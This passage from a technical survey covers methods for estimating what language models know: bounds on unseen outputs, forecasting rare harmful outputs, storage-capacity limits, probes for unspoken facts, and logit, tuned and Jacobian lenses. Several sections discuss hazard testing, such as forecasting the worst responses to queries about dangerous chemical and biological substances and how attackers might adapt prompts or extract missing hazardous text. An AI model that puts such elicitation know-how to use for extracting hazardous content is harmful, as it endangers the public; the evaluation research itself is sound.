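Often a tester cares about one particular item and has never seen it in the model's answers. If the item appears in a share p of responses, the chance that n independent responses all lack it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 responses without the item, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.3%. At that rate, the item could still appear up to 3,000 times in a million responses.

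The bound applies only to the mix of prompts that the tester sampled from. A model that never includes a theorem in its lists of 20 may state it correctly when asked for it by name, so a fact's absence from the responses to one prompt can't show that it is absent from the weights. This matters especially in hazard testing, where an attacker can choose other prompts. The bound also requires independent responses, so 20 names in one response don't count as 20 samples, and repeating a prompt with the randomness turned off adds almost no information.

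### Forecasting rare outputs

With zero hits, a tester also can't tell a rate of one in 10 billion from something far smaller. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that could make this distinction. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers and picked tokens that the models produced at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4 billion inputs, then tested how well each method could estimate those rates with only about 65,000 runs.

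One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the target token more likely and then corrects for how rare those inputs are. Another splits each of the model's activation vectors into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,000 real vectors give about 4 billion artificial ones. Its estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

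Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and so returns zero, while recombining activations tends to overestimate. They propose a gradual search through activations. At each step, the method keeps the vectors closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold. If it keeps half the vectors at each of 20 steps, the estimated probability is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. For a safety test, though, recombining activations may be preferable because it tends to overestimate. The gradual search is one of the few cases where reading internals helps estimate what sampling would eventually produce, but so far it has worked only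 for single tokens in very small models.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-size models, mostly from Anthropic. They generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they calculated the probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful sentence, rather than recording whether it succeeded. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has a small probability of producing that sentence, so researchers can tell from a few hundred failures how close the worst queries came to succeeding.

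Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

Forecasts of the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, based on samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error across all settings was about a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

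These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, but Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt. The tester must also specify the harmful output in advance, so forecasting can help with a hazard that someone already suspects but can't add unknown items to an inventory.

### A ceiling from storage capacity

A model's size limits how much it can know, whatever prompts anyone tries. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives the basic counting argument. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. If each of F facts could have any of V answers, there are V^F possible sets of facts, and a model able to learn any of them needs a different setting for each:

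F × log₂ V ≤ b × W

An 8-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter therefore can't hold more than 128 billion bits. Trained models store much less than this.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training small models on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, universities and employers. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. When the training data contained seven parts junk text to one part useful text, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, but marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

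Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their models had at most 20 million parameters, and they regard the figure as a lower bound because training may not find the best way to store the data. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the figure doesn't seem to be a universal constant.

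Converting bits into a number of facts requires assuming how many bits each fact takes. Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people have 67,200 possible birth dates, which take 16 bits to tell apart, and 300 possible universities, which take about 8. Bojie Li puts the founding year of an institution at about 9 bits. Ten bits per fact is therefore a reasonable figure for simple attributes. A fact whose answer could be any of the 6.1 million subjects in the GPT-4.1 crawl would take about 23 bits.

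| Bits stored per parameter | Capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model | Facts at 10 bits each | Facts at 23 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 billion bits | 800 million | 350 million |
| 2 | 16 billion bits | 1.6 billion | 700 million |
| 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 2.9 billion | 1.25 billion |

The middle row, at 10 bits per fact, gives a rough ceiling of 1.6 billion facts. This is generous because it assumes that the model uses none of its capacity for grammar, reasoning or the names of the subjects. A lot of junk in the training data could reduce the number to about 40 million, going by Allen-Zhu and Li's worst case. But facts that follow from a rule or from other facts take up little or no extra space, so a model could produce more true statements than the table's figures.

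The two large crawls each collected about 100 million triples, a sixteenth of that ceiling. That fraction doesn't measure how much of the models' knowledge the crawls covered, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either model, many of the triples are wrong or repeated, and there is no evidence that a real model comes close to filling its capacity with facts. The ceiling is also little help in spotting invented entries, since even Llama 4 Scout's runaway crawl of Babylon listed far too few entities to exceed any plausible storage limit.

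## Facts a model holds but does not say

Sampling a model's answers will miss any fact that the model stores but almost never outputs, no matter how many answers a tester samples. In *Inside-Out*, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues look for such facts by checking whether information inside a model separates right answers from wrong ones, even when the model doesn't produce the right answer.

### Scoring answers

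For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collect a set of candidate answers and use information from the model to give each one a score. They then pair every right answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. A K of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, which the paper calls perfect knowledge. The full definition also averages K over all wordings of the question.

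K depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the probabilities that the model gives to output tokens, and there are three of them. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer in reply to the question, and the second adjusts this for the answer's length. For the third, the researchers show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability that it replies yes. Internal scores can also use the model's activations. Here they come from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct. If the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

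One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The question has two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table gives the scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
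| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

In the first column of scores, "Volvo" outranks three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" outranks none, so K is 3/8. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranks it first. The probe's scores are low, though, so a program that listed only answers scoring above 0.5 would list nothing for this question.

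### What 1,000 answers missed

In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples, and had another language model grade them. The samples didn't include the exact reference answer for 64% of questions, so they added it to the candidate answers.

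The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and question type. Its average lead over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These figures are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. They don't mean that 40% of what a model knows is hidden. The best external score was always the model's own judgement of whether an answer was correct, so part of the gap between what models store and what they write can be detected without access to activations.

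For 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that the model had produced no other wording of the answer and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. A much larger sample might still have turned up some of these answers, since a thousand samples can miss an answer the model rarely gives.

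This is evidence that sampling misses facts, but it doesn't provide a better way to list them. The probe only scores answers that someone supplies, and in the most striking cases the researchers supplied the right one. For a question about someone's spouse, they note that there are about 8.2 billion candidates.

The probe is also far from reliable. Gekhman and colleagues' sampled answers included at least one right answer for 44% of questions, mixed in with many wrong ones. When they used the probe to choose among the samples, it picked a right answer for 23.7% of questions, compared with 21.2% for the models' default answers. Adding the reference answer where the samples lacked it raised the probe's score to 32%, so it still ranked a wrong answer first about two thirds of the time.

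### Whether the probe adds the knowledge

The main objection to this study is that a probe learns from labelled examples, so it may have abilities that the model lacks. The probe could memorise facts from its training data or learn general patterns in which answers tend to be right.

The probe's performance is unlikely to come from facts it memorised in training. Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from its training data. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The probe is linear, so it only multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Doubling its training data from 1,000 to 2,000 questions barely improved it.

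They also tried to keep the probe from learning two shortcuts. They trained it on wrong answers that the model had generated, because if they had invented the wrong answers themselves, the probe might have learned to reject any answer to which the model assigns a low probability. They also trained only on questions that the model's default answer got right. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the subject at all, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. They did not test how much difference either step made.

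General hints are harder to rule out. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave small Qwen3 models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. A probe on the smallest model's activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones about 96% of the time. With the premises removed, a probe still ranked them correctly 82% of the time, which means much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded on its own. When models wrote the conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues did not run the equivalent checks for *Inside-Out*, which would be to score each answer without its question and to train a classifier on the text alone.

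Villuri and colleagues also argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. Their smallest model answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid, and so scored 50%. But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by this probability put a valid one above an invalid one 89% of the time, and moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy to 81% without using activations. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe improved on the output probabilities by less than one percentage point.

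A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when the cut-off moves. A better prompt might change the order, however. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but *Inside-Out* tested only three.

Another check is to give the probe a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. For two of the three models they studied, probes on another model's activations did about as well on factual questions as probes on the model's own. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions, so signs that one model will answer correctly also predict that the other will.

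On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%. They gave no advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer correctly rather than ranking its answers, so their result doesn't directly confirm the one in *Inside-Out*. It does suggest that activations carry some information about a model's own memory of facts, and that a comparison without such controls can easily overstate how much.

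### Stored facts that need the right context

Calderon and colleagues look for unexpressed facts without reading the model's internals. As described earlier, they use the original Wikipedia passage to test whether a model encodes a fact and four separate questions to test whether it can recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, with and without "thinking" (writing out intermediate steps before answering). From the results, they define five knowledge profiles. The table shows the share of facts with each profile for four of the models.

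| Profile | Encoded? | Recalled? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
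| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two of the strongest models in the study, encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall between a quarter and a third. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly. Larger models mainly encode more facts. Between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

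Models fail to recall obscure facts more often than popular ones, even when they have encoded both. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% for the most visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Since a crawl depends on recall, its gaps are probably largest for obscure subjects, even in models that store a lot about them.

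Models also recognise an answer more easily than they produce one. Nearly all the models did worse on questions that reverse the order in which Wikipedia presents a fact, but this disadvantage mostly disappeared when Calderon and colleagues offered four answers to choose from.

The 95–98% figure shouldn't be applied to everything a model might know, because Wikipedia is a prominent source of training data and a passage of about 100 words can help a model guess the missing name. To limit guessing, the researchers excluded facts with obvious answers and allowed no thinking in the encoding test.

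Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems to be visible only inside a model. *Inside-Out* used one short wording per question and asked for a bare answer, and many of its questions concerned obscure subjects. The 9% of answers that were never generated may therefore include many that the model would write if it were given the surrounding text. Restoring that text for those questions would test this, but neither study did so.

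However, the encoding test relies on outputs, so it could not have detected a fact that is visible only in the model's internals. The results show that context-dependent recall is common, which makes it a plausible explanation for much of the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*, but they can't show that it explains all of that knowledge.

Both kinds of fact are hard to find when compiling an inventory. A probe can detect a fact only if the right answer is among its candidates, and the context that gets a model to state a fact is usually the surrounding text, which the compiler would already need to have. The difference between the two kinds matters more for misuse. Someone who has most of a hazardous document might get a model to supply the missing part, but a fact that only a probe can detect is of little use to anyone without access to the model's activations.

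### Facts worked out on the spot

A model can also give a correct answer that it never stored. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where Oasis played their first gig. Such a model might recall that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there that hosted early gigs by new bands. It could then correctly answer "the Boardwalk".

Inference of this kind accounted for at most about 3% of facts in any of the 13 models, and some of those may be stored facts that the encoding test missed. But the researchers chose facts that take a single step to recall and are hard to guess, so inference is probably much more common in ordinary use.

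This means that no finite list can contain everything a model is able to tell someone. Suppose a model stores the birth dates of 1,000 people. It can work out who is older in any of 499,500 pairs, without having stored any of those comparisons:

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

The model can also work out how many days separate each pair of birthdays, and it can produce any number of true statements with simple arithmetic, so no list can include everything it can derive.

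A list restricted to encoded facts could in principle be complete, because the weights hold a limited number of bits, but it would understate what the model can do. Adding rules of inference would help only a little, since a list of facts and rules doesn't show which conclusions the model will reach. Reading the model's internals doesn't solve this problem either, because a conclusion the model has never drawn isn't stored in the weights as a fact, and it can appear in the activations only after some input leads the model to work it out.

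### Estimating how much a model knows about a name

Activations can also indicate how much a model knows about a subject without revealing what it knows. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave models the words "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon. They trained a probe on the activations at the end of the name, about three quarters of the way through the layers, to predict what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly.

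The experiment used 3,472 subjects, with about five questions on each. Depending on the model, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Even a correlation of 0.68 accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in accuracy between subjects. Similar probes predicted the share of correct claims in biographies that the models wrote, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

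Such a score could show where a crawl has missed facts. If a subject has a high score but a short entry, the model probably holds more facts about it than the crawl found, and asking more questions may be worthwhile.

Activations may also help to identify subjects that a model has made up. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) compared real names with invented ones that rarely or never occurred in the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. In versions with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe at the end of the name ranked real names above invented ones more than 90% of the time. The models still gave specific details about the invented subjects. A crawler with access to activations might therefore filter out some false positives that the model's answers don't reveal. But another language model wrote the invented names, so the probe may partly have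 detected differences in style, even though the researchers told that model to imitate the backgrounds of the real names.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) extends the approach to mathematics and coding, using a model's activations to predict its success rate before it writes anything. These predictions may largely reflect how hard a problem is for any model, since Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations gave no advantage in mathematics.

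The same doubt applies to facts. In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) predicted which true statements a model would correctly identify as true, using only separate programs that turn text into vectors. On one set of facts, their best predictions for GPT-4o-mini were 91% accurate, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common outcome. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same set, the best outside program was 82% accurate, and a classifier using Llama's own activations was 73% accurate. On another set, neither method did much better than always choosing the more common outcome.

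An accurate prediction of what a model knows therefore doesn't prove that a probe has read the model's memory. Gottesman and Geva got better evidence by training Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects. The probe's scores for those subjects rose, while scores for others tended to fall. The names hadn't changed, so the probe must have picked up a change in the model. *LMEnt* (2025) could allow more precise tests, because it provides models together with a training corpus in which every mention of a subject is marked. Researchers can compare a probe's estimate with the text the model was trained on.

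## Reading activations as words: logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

A lens scores every token in the vocabulary, whereas a probe can only evaluate answers that someone supplies. The lens takes a single activation, from one layer at one token position, and returns a ranked list of words and word fragments.

Researchers mainly use three lenses. All three end by normalizing a vector (rescaling it to a standard size) and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as the model does when it picks its next token. They differ in what they do to the activation before these steps.

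### The logit lens

The logit lens does nothing beforehand. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it had come from the last layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(h))

Here h is the activation, U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores, called logits, into probabilities. The shortcut can work because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a direction that favours a word in the final layer often favours it in earlier layers too.

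When GPT-2 read "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens ranked "oreceptor" highest at first and the correct "oregressive" highest only in later layers. Many of the early guesses were similarly sensible, but some were nonsense, such as "Garland". In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", yet the lens ranked the word low there until the last few layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it. According to the post, the lens shows only part of the information in the activations.

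The logit lens hardly works on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports failures on the open models BLOOM, GPT-Neo and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no intelligible predictions before layer 21.

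The logit lens also favours certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared them with GPT-Neo's average output. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. If the lens were used to list what a model knows, this bias would make the same tokens appear on many of the lists.

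### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. Later layers may add roughly the same vector to every activation, and the logit lens leaves that vector out. The directions that carry information also drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and a vector b, which it learns separately for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(A × h + b))

Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. It takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, roughly 66 million in total. The trained lens's predictions were closer to the model's output than the logit lens's for every model family in the study. A lens trained on LLaMA also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA.

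The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than a set of correct answers, so Belrose and colleagues argue that training doesn't reward it for learning more than the model has learned. This is an advantage over many probes. But training does reward the lens for learning what later layers would work out. If activations about Mars often lead to the answer "red", the lens can best match the final output by listing "red" straight away, whether or not the model has worked out that answer by that layer.

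### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses a matrix J that records how small changes to an activation affect the model's final vectors. Suppose that adding 0.01 to the tenth number in the activation raises the third number in the final vector by 0.02 on average. The entry in the third row and tenth column of J is then 2. In full:

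J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over texts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

Each layer has its own J, averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

The condition t′ ≥ t means that J counts effects on later tokens as well as on the next one. This should help with stored facts, because "basketball" is rarely the next word after "Michael Jordan" but is likely to appear in the following sentences. Averaging over many texts is meant to capture what an activation generally makes the model likely to say, rather than how the model uses it in one context.

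Each token has a fixed direction at each layer, and its score depends on how far the activation extends in that direction. The formula in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that normalization divides all the scores by the same number, so it doesn't change their order.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as causal and the tuned lens as correlational. A tiny change to an activation doesn't trigger all the further inferences that a real thought about Mars would, so the derivative should mostly reflect what the activation already contains. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) weakens this contrast by connecting the averaged derivative to the best linear readout of a model's outputs. If activations followed a bell curve and fully determined the output, the average derivative would equal the slope from an ordinary regression. Real activations don't meet these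 conditions, so the two approaches can differ.

Fitting a J-lens takes much more computing than using one. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fitting one for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 100 texts took about 11 hours on an NVIDIA A40 processor. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest being a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

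### The same activations through each lens

Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it answered a question in two steps, first Mars, then the answer, "red". The table shows the top tokens at one position, with depth as a percentage of the model's layers.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly 38–58% | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
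| Above 58% | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Last few layers | "red" | "red" | "red" |

The tuned lens's early "red" belongs in an inventory of Sonnet's knowledge, because Sonnet knows that Mars is red. But "red" is a misleading description of what the activation contains at that depth, and it takes the place of "Mars".

To compare the lenses more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, including two-step questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. In each prompt, the model had to work out an intermediate word that the researchers knew but that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked whether each lens ranked that word among its top k tokens at any layer, for different values of k.

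The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations but large on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in the rhymes and word associations. Even a J-lens fitted on only 10 texts did better than both other lenses.

They also tested whether the model uses the directions each lens identifies. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens direction. In a separate comparison, however, the tuned lens predicted the model's next token best and the J-lens worst.

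This is good evidence that the J-lens finds more unspoken steps in Claude models than the other two lenses do, but the test is easy for all three. The researchers knew each intermediate step in advance, each was a single token, and it counted as found if it appeared at any layer. Someone reading the top ten tokens at 25 layers would have 250 entries for one position, and the test doesn't measure how many of the entries besides the correct one are wrong.

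Results on other models are more mixed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks for answers that the model Minerva-7B suppresses. In the middle-to-late layers, the J-lens found 25 of these answers and the plain logit lens found 21, and the J-lens's lead was similarly small at other depths. The J-lens had a clearer advantage in the early layers. At 16% of the model's depth, it listed rival painters for a question about the *Mona Lisa*, while the logit lens listed nothing related. From 64% onward, the two lenses gave nearly identical results.

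*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tests the lenses on images, which an adapter turns into vectors that a language model can process. The test compares the scores that each lens gives "dog" and "cat" on each patch of an image. Until about layer 45, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on patches showing a cat, apparently because it favours the word "dog" in general. From the first layer onward, the J-lens told the two animals apart. On three Qwen models, however, the J-lens was weak and the logit lens worked better in the late layers. This test is also much easier than listing what a model knows, because the lens only had to choose between two words.

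An outside attempt failed to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on the two smallest versions of GPT-2. At 33 of 34 layers across the two models, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher. But Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst on this measure, so the result doesn't contradict theirs. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens. That result is harder to dismiss because the task is closer to the J-lens's purpose. Still, most tokens in ordinary text are common words and punctuation, and the attempt didn't test whether the J-lens finds unspoken intermediate words. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Other researchers reproduced several of the original findings on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted on only 25 texts.

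### How much of a subject a lens shows

For an inventory, the important question is what share of the facts that a model knows about a subject would appear in a lens's list. The best-known measurement in this area is the attributes rate of Geva and colleagues, whose account of factual recall places many of a subject's attributes at the last token of its name. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), which applies the measure to specialist keywords, restates it roughly as follows. Project the activation onto the vocabulary, remove very common words and very short tokens, and keep the top k. If A is a prepared set of tokens related to the subject, then

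attributes rate = |top k ∩ A| / k

The attributes rate measures what share of the lens's list relates to the subject, not how much of the subject the list covers. If k is 50, A contains 1,000 tokens, and 30 of the top 50 are in A, the attributes rate is 60%, but the list contains only 3% of A. The set A also consists of related words, and a word such as "Chicago" may relate to a person in several ways.

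*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) comes closer to counting facts. It uses an "entity lens" to read the activation at a subject's name, before the text mentions any relation. For each of 14 relations, the researchers recorded how often the correct object was among the lens's top five tokens. They also had the model continue phrases such as "Here are some facts about" followed by the name, and recorded how often the object appeared in the first 90 tokens.

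Across the 14 relations, the two rates had a rank correlation of 0.57, so the lens tended to show the kinds of facts that the model also stated in free writing. This could limit a lens's usefulness for filling gaps in a crawl, since both may miss the same obscure facts. But the correlation is moderate and rests on only 14 relations, so the lens might still add some facts that free writing leaves out.

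The activations at a subject's name hold more information than a lens's short list can show. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a separate probe for each relation on activations at the subject's last token. In all five models tested, the probes could identify the first token of the right object for subjects outside their training data. The paper included only facts that each model already recalled, and such probes require a chosen relation and labelled examples. A general lens needs neither, but its single list has limited room for all of a subject's attributes.

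*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about images. The residual stream held nearly all the details of a scene, including those the question wasn't about. The tuned lens scores of the top two tokens, tracked across the layers, retained much of this information. However, the researchers recovered it by training classifiers on the scores, and someone reading only the two tokens wouldn't see, for example, the colour of an object in the background.

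Even a correct list of words doesn't show how they are related, as with Sukarno and Bangkok. A reader who turns the list into fact triples has to supply the relations, probably from their own knowledge. With an unfamiliar chemical, they could add a false entry or miss a true one.

### Concepts without a token

A lens can only list words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. When Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario about blackmail, the J-lens listed the fragment "black". For a question that depended on photosynthesis, it listed "phot". A reader can guess the full words from context here, but technical terms are mostly long, rare names that tokenizers split into many pieces, so this limit would probably affect an inventory of a specialist domain more than one of everyday topics.

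Gurnee and colleagues built a partial remedy, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to it without using it. They averaged the model's activations at the ends of these passages and compared this average with those for other words. On two-step questions whose intermediate word was one to four tokens long, the template lens found long words about as often as short ones, while the J-lens's success fell sharply with length.

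Like the tuned lens, the template lens tends to show the model's final answer instead of the intermediate steps. Some words also appeared on a large share of its lists for no apparent reason, and the researchers removed them from its vocabulary. Most importantly for an inventory, someone must choose the words in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens produces mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain something the lens can't read. The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in those layers comes almost entirely from the vector b, which is the same for every input, so it mostly lists tokens that are likely in any text.

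### What lies outside the verbalizable part

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of an activation the J-lens can account for. They approximated each activation as closely as possible by combining a few token directions, typically no more than 25, and they call the set of vectors that can be built this way the J-space. The J-space part explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variation in the activations than random directions would.

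The 10% is a share of variance, which measures the size of a signal rather than how many facts it carries, so the lens may show more or less than 10% of what the model knows. Much of the rest appears to be routine information about text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into a large dictionary of features. At most about 15% of these features were both closely aligned with the J-space and more than cues to output a particular token. Many of the features outside the J-space tracked things like section headers or the first digit of a page range.

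The verbalizable part strongly influences what the model can report. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split each item's vector into a J-space part, which held about 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part for another item's put that item among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

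A model can still use information that the lens doesn't list. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the prompt asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage, and the model answered "46".

This also seems to apply to some factual knowledge. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, barely changed. Scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell below those of Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5. The model could apparently still recognise many correct answers without the words the J-lens would have shown. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a piece of knowledge,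 particularly if the model would use that knowledge only to choose among options.

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Ostrow and colleagues showed that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across contexts. If so, it could overlook information the model uses only in one narrow setting.

### False entries

The J-lens probably produces spurious entries too, because it replaces all the remaining layers with one average matrix, while the true effect of an activation varies from text to text. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of the top tokens at some positions. These could be noise, fragments of concepts that have no single token, or real content that they failed to recognise. They haven't measured how often this happens.

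Related words are a subtler problem because they can be mistaken for findings. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens output already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists of related words, nearly all 80 members of the category appeared within the first few items, including those the model hadn't read yet. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any time. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category through its members. Each listed animal reflects something active in the model, but not a separate thought about that animal or a fact about sharks.

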